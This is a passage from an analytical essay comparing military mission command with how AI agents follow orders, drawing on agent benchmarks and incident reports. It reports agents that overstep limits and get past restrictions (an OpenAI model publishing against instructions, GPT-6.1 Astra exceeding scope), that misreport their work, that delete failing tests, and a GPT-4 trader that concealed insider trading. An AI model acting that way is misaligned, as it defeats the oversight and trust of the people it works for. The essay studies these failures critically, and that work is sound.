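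Lythgoe's stronger point is that commanders often overestimate how much control they need because they confuse risk with uncertainty. If a unit that advances beyond a certain line will probably be counterattacked where no help can reach it, the commander knows enough to set a limit. If he doesn't know what is beyond the line, a limit prevents the unit from reacting to whatever it finds. Lythgoe suggests that American officers are also cautious by temperament. Officers selected for the Army War College scored lower than the general population on openness to experience, and those selected for brigade command scored lower still. He writes that openness goes with less risk-taking, which would make these officers bolder than average, but he presumably means the reverse. Either way, a personality score is only indirect evidence of how someone writes orders.

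How an army treats mistakes matters for the same reason. Storr predicts that if an army doesn't protect people who make honest mistakes, "the good will leave and only the obedient, subservient and unimaginative will stay". Suppose that, in the ten-step example, punishment eliminates false alarms among skilled officers but makes them so cautious that they act on only 20 per cent of the failed assumptions, down from 80. Their chance of completing the task falls from 0.84 to 0.66 at *p* = 0.95, and from 0.64 to 0.27 at *p* = 0.85. With the nervous recruits, who raise a false alarm three times in ten, the same severity would raise the chance at *p* = 0.95 from 0.22 to 0.64. A commander who has only led recruits could therefore learn from experience that punishing initiative works, and go on to punish it in skilled officers, who do worse as a result.

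## Do the same gaps appear when an AI agent carries out a plan?

All three gaps appear when an AI agent carries out a plan. Researchers can measure them more precisely than an army can by running the same task thousands of times and changing one sentence of the order between runs. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, agents usually guessed when an order left something out, followed written plans loosely and did worse when their tools failed. Some of these failures have causes that don't affect human captains. However, agents aren't affected by fear and exhaustion, which come first in Clausewitz's list.

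### How an agent works through a plan

An AI agent is a language model running inside a program called a harness. The issuer writes a goal, and the issuer, the harness's designers or the model itself may add a plan. The harness gives the model this text and a list of tools. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that follows. The model proposes an action, such as editing a file or running a command. The harness carries it out and returns the result, which the model reads before proposing the next action.

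At every turn the model can take the plan's next step, try another method, rewrite the remaining steps, ask the issuer a question or stop. These are close to the captain's five choices at the bridge, but the agent doesn't need a separate moment of decision, because its choice is the next action the model produces. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the plan is only advisory. It is a few lines near the start of a text that grows with every result, and the harness doesn't enforce it.

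### One task through all three gaps

Suppose that the owner of an online shop gives an agent this order:

> Show prices at the checkout in the customer's own currency.
> 1. Add a conversion function to the file currency.py.
> 2. Make the checkout page use it.
> 3. Clean up the tests.
> 4. Run the tests, and release the change if they pass.

The tests are small programs that check whether the shop's software still works.

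The plan fails at step 1 because the file doesn't exist. A colleague moved the currency code last month. This is a knowledge gap, and the owner could have closed it by checking the list of files. When the agent tries to open the file, it gets an error message. It can then search for the currency code and work on it in its new place, which is a sensible local adaptation. Or it can create a new file called currency.py, which complies with the plan but leaves the shop with two sets of currency code that may produce different prices.

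At step 3, the owner wants the agent to merge duplicate tests and rename confusing ones, but the agent deletes eleven tests, including two that fail because the new code rounds some prices wrongly. The instruction to "clean up" is as ambiguous as "hold the bridge", and the result is an alignment gap. The owner may not notice for weeks, because all the remaining tests pass at step 4.

The effects gap appears after the release. The agent has changed each price from a number, 20, to text, "€20", to show the currency. The owner would have approved of this, and the checkout looks right. That night the invoicing service, a separate program that reads the same prices, fails because it can't add up text.

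Unlike the enemy's move upstream at the bridge, this problem could have been found beforehand, because a list of every program that reads the prices would have included the invoicing service. So this effects gap came from a knowledge gap. That is probably common in software, which doesn't try to defeat a plan as an enemy does, although other people and agents may change the same system while the agent is working.

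### Orders that leave something out

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 48 practical computer tasks, such as setting access permissions and transcribing audio. Each task had one complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. Context means facts the agent needs, such as which file holds the right data, and constraints are the same as boundaries. Five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4 Pro, tried every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the task and respected the constraints of the complete version.

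| Version of the order | Finished the task | Respected the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

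Agents without clear context processed about 60 per cent more text than agents with complete orders but failed more often, perhaps because the extra processing went into searching through possible data sources. Using a stronger model did not make up for an incomplete order. The two GPT models succeeded most often with complete orders but came fourth and fifth of five on the incomplete versions.

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of poor judgement, because Huang and colleagues put forbidden tools within the agent's reach without telling it they were forbidden. A captain who doesn't know about the guns north of the railway might well take the northern lane too, and the study has no human comparison. The row does show that an issuer can't tell from a finished task whether the agent stayed within its limits. The row for ambiguous constraints is a fairer test of judgement, since those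 agents had some wording to work from, and more than half of their runs still broke a constraint.

Agents asked for clarification in only about one run in ten in three of the harnesses, and about one in four in the fourth, NullClaw. Nobody answered their questions during the experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated how answers would have changed the results. They replaced the result of each run in which the agent had asked with the average result for the same model and harness given a complete order. By this estimate, answers would raise the success rate from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2 per cent when constraints were missing. An agent may notice that it doesn't know what to produce, but it has little reason to ask about a prohibition it hasn't been told about.

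In an earlier experiment, agents could get answers to their questions. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) took 500 real software faults from a public test set and used a model to shorten the descriptions until important details were missing. A second model played the user and answered questions from the full description. The agents hardly ever asked unless instructed to. When required to ask, they fixed up to 74 per cent more faults than agents given only the short description. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 per cent of the success rate it had with the full description, and Llama 3.1 reached 54 per cent.

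Vijayvargiya and colleagues also tested whether models could tell complete descriptions from incomplete ones. Only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 did this well, with accuracies of 89 and 84 per cent. Accuracy counts missed problems and false alarms alike, though they had very different consequences in the ten-step illustration. All six models are now old, but the low rate of questions in *AM-Bench* suggests that newer models are also reluctant to ask.

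Ji and colleagues studied orders where a wrong guess destroys something. They wrote 69 tasks from the running of online services, such as deleting old files or undoing a release, and based each on a documented incident, a known weakness or the behaviour of a real tool. They varied the wording of every task in 32 ways, making the intended action, its target and the possible damage more or less clear. Five combinations of model and harness worked without asking for approval. Depending on the combination, they hit a wrong target or went further than necessary in 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of the runs where they acted.

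A vague target did the most harm. When the order named the target exactly, 67.9 per cent of the runs in which the agent acted were safe, meaning that it did the right thing and nothing more. When the order said something like "the old one" and several objects fitted, only 8.6 per cent were safe. A sensible captain makes more certain before blowing up a bridge than before trying a track, but these agents showed no such caution. They acted almost as often on shared or live systems (64.0 per cent of runs) as on isolated ones (65.5 per cent).

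How often the agents asked questions depended on both the model and the harness. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in roughly four runs in ten, and DeepSeek-V4 in fewer than two in a hundred. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in its maker's harness as in another, possibly because that harness includes a tool for questions. Most of the models were small, and the scoring recognised only one correct action for each task, so the exact rates matter less than the differences between them.

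### How closely agents follow a plan

Liu and colleagues ran the largest study of plan-following, with 21,120 runs in which one of four models tried to fix software faults. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the fault, change the code and check the change. They scored each run on how many phases it included, how many came in the right order and how little it added to the plan, then took the geometric mean of the three scores. An agent that only found the code and changed it would get 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for adding nothing, for an overall score of about 0.63 (the cube root of 0.25).

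Devstral-small, a model that specialises in programming, followed the plan's phases in order but added its own steps. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the fault when the problem was easy and kept closer to the plan when it was hard. DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least. All four models, even those that had mostly ignored the plan, fixed fewer faults without one. The models generally did worse with a plan that was missing a phase than with no plan. They fixed more faults when the harness repeated the plan every five steps, which suggests that they had partly lost track of it as the text grew.

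The standard plan sometimes caused the failure. After allowing for luck, each model fixed between 4 and 16 faults without a plan that it had not fixed with one. In these cases the model followed the plan by trying to reproduce the fault first, wrote an incorrect test, and then kept changing the code to satisfy that test. Liu and colleagues also suspect that the models had seen some of these faults and their solutions in training. Compliance was 13 per cent lower on a newer, harder set of faults, but they could use only 31 faults from that set.

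*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) covers real projects rather than test problems. Developers in these projects keep a file of standing instructions for any agent that works on their code. The study examined 6,541 changes by agents in 268 public projects and could check 2,053 instructions against them. On average, agents complied 59.8 per cent of the time, but they followed most instructions either almost always or almost never. Part of this split may occur because an instruction that applied to only one change can score only 0 or 100 per cent. If the rest is real, developers can't treat the average as the chance that an agent will follow any particular instruction.

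Low compliance with a plan doesn't always mean there is an alignment gap. If a program's owner wants a fault fixed and doesn't care how, an agent that skips a phase but still fixes the fault has left no gap. Liu and colleagues agree that strict compliance is neither necessary nor always useful.

Lucy Suchman made a similar argument about people in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), which became a book in 1987. Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, objected to the view, then common in artificial intelligence, that a plan comes before an action and prescribes it in every detail. She thought that plans were resources for action and did not determine it. A canoeist may study the rapids from above and plan a route, but once in the water she responds to the current. For the same reason, Suchman thought no one could settle in advance what an instruction would mean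 in every situation. People understand each other because they notice misunderstandings and repair them as they go.

Today's agents seem to fit Suchman's description better than the planning programs she criticised, because they use a plan as one resource among several. But an agent can also depart from a plan out of habit, whatever the situation. When Liu and colleagues told Devstral-small to change the code before reproducing the fault, it still reproduced the fault first. In the study by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, the model Qwen 3 Coder asked the user which files to change, received the answer and then searched for the files anyway. Agents that rarely ask questions also miss most chances to repair misunderstandings, and Suchman considered such repair essential.

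### What happens when an action fails

*Bench2Robust* (2026) tests how agents react when their tools break. It adds tool failures to existing tests of customer service and tool use. Depending on the failure, the agent should try again, switch to an equivalent tool or recognise that nothing will work. These responses correspond to the captain's choices to carry on, change the method or stop. Seven models attempted ten groups of tasks, and in 69 of the 70 combinations the model did worse when tools failed, by up to 46.7 percentage points.

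Such failures are easier to handle if the tool reports an error. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), which surveys this research, agents that queried databases did about as well with the raw error message as with an explanation fitted to the database. The important thing was to notice the failure and try again. *PALADIN* (2025) lists ways that agents mishandle a broken tool, such as repeating the same steps endlessly or reporting a success that never happened.

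The broken invoicing service is harder because it gives the agent no error message. *When Tools Fail* (2026) notes that earlier tests largely neglected such silent failures, and that an early error can spread through every later step. *MAESTRO* (2026), a study of systems of several agents, found that runs with wrong results often finished without any sign of trouble. Good recovery from visible errors is therefore weak evidence that an agent would find the invoicing problem.

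Ji and colleagues provide the best measurements of unwanted side effects. When a task changed one self-contained object, such as a file, agents went beyond what was necessary in 14.4 to 37.6 per cent of runs, depending on the type of task. The rate was 59.8 per cent for tasks that changed something many programs share, such as the rules for routing visitors. It was 77.2 per cent for shared settings such as storage limits and alarms, though they consider this figure only a rough indication because they had few tasks of this type. The prices in the online shop are shared in the same way.

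### Cemri and colleagues' failure categories

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) closely examined 150 records of systems in which several agents divide up the work, and defined 14 ways these systems fail. They then labelled more than 1,600 records from seven systems. They attributed 44.2 per cent of failures to the design of the system, 32.3 per cent to misalignment between agents and 23.5 per cent to poor checking of the result. The models were from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation, so these proportions may have changed.

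The table compares some of these failures with the gaps, following the short definitions in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026). The last column is an interpretation and does not come from either work.

| Failure | Share | Closest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the task's instructions | 11.8% | Alignment |
| Drifts away from the task | 7.4% | Alignment |
| Stops before the task is complete | 6.2% | Alignment |
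| Goes ahead without asking, though the task is unclear | 6.8% | Knowledge or alignment |
| Disregards another agent's contribution | 1.9% | Coordination |
| Keeps information from another agent | 0.8% | Coordination |
| Approves a wrong result | 9.1% | None, but it hides the others |

The two schemes match best for the alignment gap, but Cemri and colleagues classify failures by where in the system something went wrong, while Bungay classifies them by which two things differ. If a second agent had approved the deletion of the shop's tests, the incident could count under Cemri's scheme as ignoring instructions, failing to ask or approving a wrong result, but for the owner it would be a single alignment gap.

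More than half of the failures don't appear in the table. Some of them, such as repeating finished steps, are closer to Clausewitz's friction in the narrow sense, because a better order wouldn't prevent them. None of the 14 types in Cemri and colleagues' list describes an action that works as intended but does damage elsewhere, so the list leaves out the effects gap. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), a broader classification, placed 63 per cent of the failures it collected from the code-sharing site GitHub in types that the list doesn't cover.

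*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) matches the gaps more closely. It sorts 170 failed runs into nine causes, according to the first error from which the agent never recovered. It also divides the alignment gap in two, separating agents that depart from a correct plan (roughly 24 per cent of all the runs) from those that misunderstand the goal and make a wrong plan (8 per cent). Incomplete orders caused a third of the failures in simulated shop service but none in general web and file tasks, so the mix of causes depends heavily on the task.

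The most common cause, at about 31 per cent, was misreading what a tool had returned. Neither Bungay's triangle nor a better order deals with this directly, because the agent already had the fact it needed. Similarly, the officers before Pearl Harbor had warnings but misjudged them.

### Limits of the comparison with soldiers

Danger doesn't make an agent overestimate the enemy, and an agent doesn't get tired. Its nearest equivalent to fatigue is that a plan influences it less as the text it is working from grows. The harness can fix that immediately by repeating the plan, while a tired company needs hours of sleep. An agent also has no career to protect, so it can't become timid for the reason Storr gave, that armies punish honest mistakes. Its training may have the opposite effect, because Ji and colleagues think that rewarding models for completing tasks teaches them to act when they should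 hesitate, though they didn't test this.

Copies of a model are less independent of one another than captains are. *MAESTRO* found that different models fail in characteristic ways, which suggests that two copies of one model will tend to make the same mistake. The repeated runs in *AM-Bench* also suggest this. Averaged over the incomplete orders, DeepSeek-V4 Flash succeeded in 24.8 per cent of runs. If every run had that chance independently, it would succeed at least once in three attempts about 57 per cent of the time, and all three times about 1.5 per cent of the time. The actual figures were 39.9 and 11.0 per cent. Some of the difference must come from tasks that are hard for any executor, but an issuer who asks a second copy to check the first still learns less than he might expect. Adding agents doesn't help either if they pass errors on. *AgentAsk* (2025) examined 824 records of agents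 working together and found that one mistake in a message could bring down a whole system.

The most serious limit is that the case for freedom assumes the subordinate wants what the commander wants. Clausewitz's reluctant officers and Joe's bonus show how that assumption can fail among people. For agents, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes incompetent failure, which comes from unreliability, from competent failure, in which an agent pursues its own goals with some skill. Competent failure is part of the problem researchers call AI alignment, which concerns a system's goals in general, while the alignment gap concerns a single order.

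The shop's deleted tests could be either kind of failure. The agent may have misread "clean up", in which case a clearer order would have prevented the deletion. Or training that rewarded passing tests may have left it with a tendency to make tests pass by any means, in which case explaining the purpose may change little. A commander could ask a captain what he thought the order was for, but a model's account of its own action may not describe what caused it. The owner can instead restore the tests and run the task fifty times with an order that forbids deleting any. If the agent still deletes any, ambiguity wasn't the cause.

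## Which remedies work for AI agents: more detail, clearer intent or freedom to adapt?

AI agents do best when an order is exact about the result, the object to work on and the limits, and leaves out whatever the agent can find for itself. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 support this well. They offer much less evidence for the main idea behind intent-based orders, that executors do a task better when they know the reason for it. Freedom to adapt helps when a plan rests on a false assumption, but some of the most capable agents have used it to exceed their limits.

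### More detail

Many software teams keep a file of standing instructions that the harness loads at the start of every task. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested whether such files help. Four coding agents attempted 138 tasks from 12 little-known projects whose developers had written a file, and 300 tasks from popular projects that had none. Each agent worked without a file, with a model-generated file and, where one existed, with the developers' file.

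The generated files lowered the success rate in five of eight comparisons. On average, it fell by 2 per cent on the little-known projects and 0.5 per cent on the popular ones, which could be chance, but costs rose by 23 and 20 per cent respectively. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 per cent, which could also be chance, and raised costs by up to 19 per cent.

The agents did act on the instruction files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which made the work more expensive. Descriptions of a project's layout didn't help them reach the relevant code sooner. GPT-5.1 mini sometimes searched for the instruction file and read it several times, although the harness had already given it the text.

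This study varied a different kind of detail from *AM-Bench*, where agents did far worse when part of the order was vague or missing, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Gloaguen and colleagues had a model turn each task from the little-known projects into a precise description of about 210 words, so the agents already knew what to produce. The files mostly added information the agents could find by looking around. Moltke's rule, that an order should contain everything subordinates can't work out for themselves and nothing else, predicts both results. The study of files measured only whether the software worked, but teams often write these files to enforce conventions that no test checks.

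Stricter wording can also backfire. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) covers cases where a user asks for something that the standing instructions forbid. On average, models obeyed a simple prohibition 78.3 per cent of the time, and a firmer one, which explicitly rejected attempts to override it, 93.2 per cent of the time. With the strictest wording, compliance fell to 85.0 per cent. DeepSeek V3.1 dropped from 88.6 per cent with the firmer wording to 41.1 per cent with the strictest, while Qwen 3 235B improved at each step, from 33.1 to 70.6 to 82.0 per cent. An issuer therefore has to test the wording on the model he uses.

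An agent also doesn't always apply a rule just because the order contains it. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), three models made poker decisions under four kinds of prompt, one of which included the rule for the theoretically best play. Including the rule didn't reliably bring any model's decisions closer to it.

### A stated purpose

Suppose the owner of the online shop had told his agent to clean up the tests "so that we can see what broke when something fails". Deleting a failing test would clearly work against that purpose. So would rewriting it to always pass, which the owner might never have thought to forbid. The best argument for stating a purpose to an agent is that a list of prohibitions covers only the cases its author foresaw.

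*Think Before You Act* (2026) applies the argument to the rules that govern agents. It recommends giving a reason with every rule and describing wanted as well as forbidden behaviour. The recommendation rests largely on research into how people in organisations comply with rules. Those findings may well apply to models trained on human writing, but this still needs to be tested.

The experiments that look most like tests of intent varied how clearly the order stated what was wanted, not whether it explained why. Ji and colleagues varied "intent clarity", meaning how plainly the order named the action, such as deleting or restarting. Among runs in which the agents acted, the share that were safe fell from 50.9 per cent with the clearest wording to 29.4 per cent with the vaguest. A vague target did far more damage, since agents could often work out the action once they were sure of the object.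 *AM-Bench* blurred or left out the goal, meaning the result wanted. Both studies are good evidence for stating the end state and the target, but neither kept these fixed and varied only the reason. The owner could test this by giving the order a few hundred times with the reason and a few hundred times without, and counting the deleted tests.

A purpose can also weaken a rule. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) describes agents that buy goods for a company whose policy requires certified suppliers. The agents weighed the policy against saving the company money, and when they broke it, they openly justified doing so. An owner who reads the justification can at least correct the agent. In an earlier experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2024), GPT-4 played a stock trader under pressure from its manager, made an illegal insider trade and then concealed its reasoning.

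An issuer can reduce this risk by stating which consideration takes priority. "Cut costs" may lead the agent to break the policy to save money, whereas "cut costs, buying only from certified suppliers" makes the policy a boundary. Only the second order passes Bungay's test of clear intent, because the agent can tell from it whether to accept a cheaper, uncertified supplier.

### Clarifying questions

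Most agents rarely ask questions, but *CLEAT* (2026) presents a method for training them when to ask. On a standard test, the trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6 per cent of the vague instructions and correctly judged 83.95 per cent of all instructions as vague or clear. If the second figure pools both kinds of instruction, the agent did worse on the clear ones and asked needlessly about at least 16 per cent of them.

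*Asking What Matters* (2026) studied agents that question a simulated user before starting a software task. It warns that excess questions can take up the user's time without improving the result, because the irrelevant answers cancel out anything useful the agent learns.

The harness can matter as much as the model. Huang and colleagues estimate that agents in the NullClaw harness, which ask questions most often, were 2.3 percentage points behind agents in the Codex harness when nobody answered, but would have been 6.4 points ahead with full answers. Comparing harnesses without answering agents' questions therefore puts harnesses whose agents ask more at a disadvantage.

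Agents don't always ask questions when a mistake would do the most harm. In tests by Ji and colleagues, agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but hardly more often when the action would affect a shared or live system. When the action became vaguer instead, questions increased and then declined. Claude Haiku 4.5, working in its maker's harness, asked in 30.2 per cent of runs at the clearest of four levels, 63.1 per cent at the third and 49.6 per cent at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues suggest that when the target is missing, the agent can ask a question somebody can answer, such as which of three branches to delete, while a vague wish gives it nothing specific to ask about. If they are right, questions are a good remedy for a knowledge gap when the agent can see the candidates, but a poor one when it doesn't know what is missing.

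An agent can also state an assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that write research reports, distinguishes this from asking and from failing to notice that anything is unclear. If the assumption is right, the user loses nothing, and if it is wrong, the agent only has to rewrite the report. But if the agent is deleting a database, the user would read the assumption too late to stop it.

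### A machine backbrief

Before acting, the shop's agent could restate the order and its plan, and wait for approval:

> You want customers to see checkout prices in their own currency. currency.py no longer exists, so I'll add the conversion function where the currency code is now. I'll store each price as text, with its currency sign. I'll remove duplicate tests and any that fail. Then I'll run the remaining tests and release the change if they pass.

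The owner would stop the agent at "any that fail". He would also learn that a colleague had moved the file. He might overlook the problem with storing prices as text, because he would have to remember that the invoicing service reads the same prices. A backbrief is a good remedy for the alignment gap, but it reveals an unwanted effect only if the issuer knows something the agent doesn't. As with the company commanders, he should also ask what the agent will do if something goes wrong, for example if the new code fails an old test.

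A backbrief helps only if somebody reads it. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, that users of its coding agent approve 93 per cent of permission requests. Perhaps nearly all the requests were reasonable, but Anthropic introduced a more automatic mode partly because people tire of approving them. One request to approve a plan will probably get more attention than forty requests to approve single commands. The plan also shows the owner where the steps lead, which is hard to see from individual commands.

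The agent may also do something different from what it announced. Liu and colleagues found that agents follow plans loosely, so the owner should compare the approved plan with the harness's record of what the agent did, not just with the agent's own summary.

### PLANEX and the triangle table

Researchers faced the problem of outdated plans long before language models existed. Around 1970, the Stanford Research Institute built Shakey, a wheeled robot that could push boxes from room to room. One program, STRIPS, planned its actions, and another, PLANEX, carried them out. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (1972), by Richard Fikes, Peter Hart and Nils Nilsson, describes how the two programs worked together.

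Suppose the robot is in a hall and must bring a box from the storeroom to the office. The plan has three steps: go into the storeroom, push the box into the hall, and push it into the office. PLANEX receives the plan along with a triangle table, a grid that records what each step needs and what supplies it. Each step has a row for its needs and a column for the facts it makes true. An extra column holds the facts true at the start, and an extra row holds the goal. The filled part of the grid forms a triangle because a step can rely only on what came before it.

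To find out whether the plan still works from step 3, PLANEX takes everything that step 3 and the goal need, and removes what step 3 itself will supply. Doing the same for every step gives this list:

| Part of the plan still to do | What must be true now |
|---|---|
| Steps 1, 2 and 3 | The robot is in the hall, the box is in the storeroom, and both doors are open |
| Steps 2 and 3 | The robot and the box are in the storeroom, and both doors are open |
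| Step 3 | The robot and the box are in the hall, and the office door is open |
| Nothing | The box is in the office |

After each action, PLANEX searches for the lowest line that is true and continues from there. If somebody has already moved the box into the hall, the robot skips to step 3. If the box slips and stays in the storeroom, the robot repeats step 2. If the storeroom door closes once the box is out, nothing changes, because no remaining step needs that door open. If somebody shuts the office door while the box is still outside, no line is true, and PLANEX calls STRIPS to make a new plan.

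The method avoids both mistakes in the ten-step illustration, missing a failed assumption and doubting a sound one, as long as the assumption is in the table and the robot's sensors are right. But it doesn't check anything else. If somebody had left a glass on top of the box, the robot could have pushed the box into the office and broken the glass while every condition in the table held.

A language-model agent has no such table, but it can handle events that no designer listed. When the currency file is missing, it can search for the code, whereas STRIPS could have found the code only if its designers had given it a way to represent moved files. But nothing makes the model check an assumption that hasn't produced an error message, and it may change a plan that was still working.

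The two approaches would combine well. The model could write the conditions for each step in its plan, and the harness could test them automatically. For the shop, the conditions for release could be that every test from before the change still exists, unless the owner approved its removal, and that every program that reads prices still runs on a copy of the shop. The agent could find those programs by searching the code, and running them on the copy would have caught the invoicing fault before the release. If a condition failed, the agent could replan on its own as long as the new plan kept the same target and boundaries, but would otherwise have to ask.

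### What OpenAI and Anthropic want from their models

Both companies publish documents on how their models should behave, and both give the purpose of an instruction a limited role. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". Models should follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and the applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. When it is unclear how to apply the Model Spec, models should use its preamble, which sets out the broader aims, to help decide. A model can therefore use the purpose to interpret an instruction, but not to replace it.

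Since September 2025, the Model Spec has also covered long tasks that an agent does largely on its own. The user and the agent should agree on a scope that defines which intermediate goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. The agent shouldn't widen this scope without approval.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution relies more on judgement. It mostly explains reasons instead of listing rules, and Claude should look for the aim behind a request and read it neither too literally nor too liberally. But it also contains a few absolute prohibitions that no argument should override. For long tasks, it warns Claude against convincing itself that a safeguard or boundary doesn't apply. Claude should report that it can't do a task as specified rather than get round the safeguard, and should take particular care before destructive actions.

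Anthropic's approach resembles Vandergriff's view that initiative depends on a professional culture that no set of techniques can replace. OpenAI's chain of command looks more like an ordinary military hierarchy. But both companies want an agent to go by the purpose of an instruction when its wording is unclear, and to stop at a limit. These documents describe what the companies are aiming for, and their models may not fully behave that way.

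### When the purpose competes with the limit

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes problems with an internal model that can work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when a technical restriction blocked them, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way to act outside its limits. In one case, OpenAI had told it to share its results only within the company, but the public project it was working on asked contributors to publish theirs, and the model published its results. The two instructions conflicted, so the order was partly at fault. But the model also had to get past a restriction to publish, and it should have inferred from that which instruction to follow.

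The same persistence had helped the model disprove a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, so OpenAI had reason to keep it. OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole course of the work and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, it found that the safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions and missed only minor ones. It published no figures for this and was judging its own safeguards.

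OpenAI's remark about memory suggests that some apparent disobedience is forgetting. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) examines one way this happens. When the text an agent is working from grows too long, the harness replaces it with a summary, which may omit boundaries that were not part of the main task. An issuer who sees only the result can't tell whether the agent forgot a boundary or defied it. The harness can prevent this by keeping the boundaries outside the text it summarises and adding them back after each summary.

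Forgetting doesn't explain every failure. The British government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, in simulated security exercises. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model sometimes recognised that an action was outside its permitted scope and took it anyway. It reasoned that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it, though in some tests the order had said that anything not listed was out of scope. The institute ran the tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. Even so, a clearer statement of purpose would hardly have helped, because the model already understood the limit.

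In late September, OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. The inaccurate disclosure also weakens the case for relying on backbriefs, which are of little use if the agent misreports. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had improved at finishing tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to get a model to push through obstacles and still stay within its scope.

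These agents had too narrow an idea of the purpose, as a defender of intent-based orders could point out. A person who asks for a task to be finished also wants his other systems left alone and his restrictions respected, and an agent that fully understood him would know this. That is a good reason to train models to take the wider purpose into account. But understanding the purpose isn't enough unless the agent also shares the issuer's aims, and that is in doubt. An army can watch an officer for years before it trusts him with an independent command, while an AI developer replaces its models every few months. GPT-6.1 Astra apparently did worse on scope and honesty than its predecessor, so a good record with one version is only modest evidence about the next.

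The same incidents don't justify detailed orders, though, because an agent that goes past a boundary it understands can also depart from prescribed steps. Very tight limits would again produce agents that give up at the first missing file.

### Mission command for machines

Military writers have debated whether mission command can include machines since before language-model agents existed. In a 2020 paper, the security analyst Robert Bunker pointed out that military theorists had only thought about mission command among people. According to a summary by the Association of the United States Army, he held that machines lack morals and emotions and don't understand "honor, integrity or self-sacrifice". He called for a full review of how machines would work under the doctrine.

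Benjamin Jensen, a professor at the Marine Corps University, seems to have become more optimistic about using AI under mission command. In C4ISRNET's *One key to artificial intelligence on the battlefield* (2019), he called mission command "a management of trust" and asked whether handing choices to algorithms was irreconcilable with it. In *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, Jensen and Kwon (2025) suggested that a soldier could give a swarm of drones an objective, a broader purpose, limitations and preferences. The system could reply with a kind of backbrief, an estimate of the mission's chance of success.

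Their condition is that the soldier and the algorithm share a set of reference points. Officers build these up through map exercises, war games and the study of past battles, and Jensen and Kwon want the army to record such experience as data for machines. This addresses the unwritten expectations that Pigeau and McCann include in a commander's intent. It helps a machine understand the commander but doesn't show that the machine will pursue what he wants, which was the problem with the model that recognised its limits.

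The Australian Army Research Centre has published a stricter version of the condition. An AI that couldn't interpret its superior commander's intent would cause "a total breakdown" of mission command. An AI commander would also have to explain its own intent to the people and machines under it.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that people should command autonomous weapons and vehicles through intent instead of controlling them continuously. An enemy can jam the radio link that continuous control needs, and waiting for a human slows the machine down. Their table, which draws on Bunker's paper, rates whether each principle of mission command can apply to machines:

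| Principle | Applies to machines? |
|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no |
| Commander's intent | Yes and no |
| Mission orders | Yes and no |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no |
| Risk acceptance | Yes |
| Competence | Yes |

A commander may gain confidence in a machine, they explain, but the machine can't trust him in return. They also think machines are well suited to accepting risk because machines can calculate it, which is probably too generous. The agents tested by Ji and colleagues acted about as often on live systems as on isolated ones. Language models that run software tools differ from military robots, but an agent has to notice a risk before it can calculate it. The argument from jamming also shows only why an army would want to delegate to machines, not that the machines are fit for it.

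*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) separates command, which sets the intent and the starting conditions, from control, which changes them as events develop. But even an agent that only gathers information for a commander shapes his decision, because it chooses which sources to consult. If the battalion commander asks an agent for the best route to the bridge and it never checks the ridge track, he still gives the order, but the agent has already made part of the choice.

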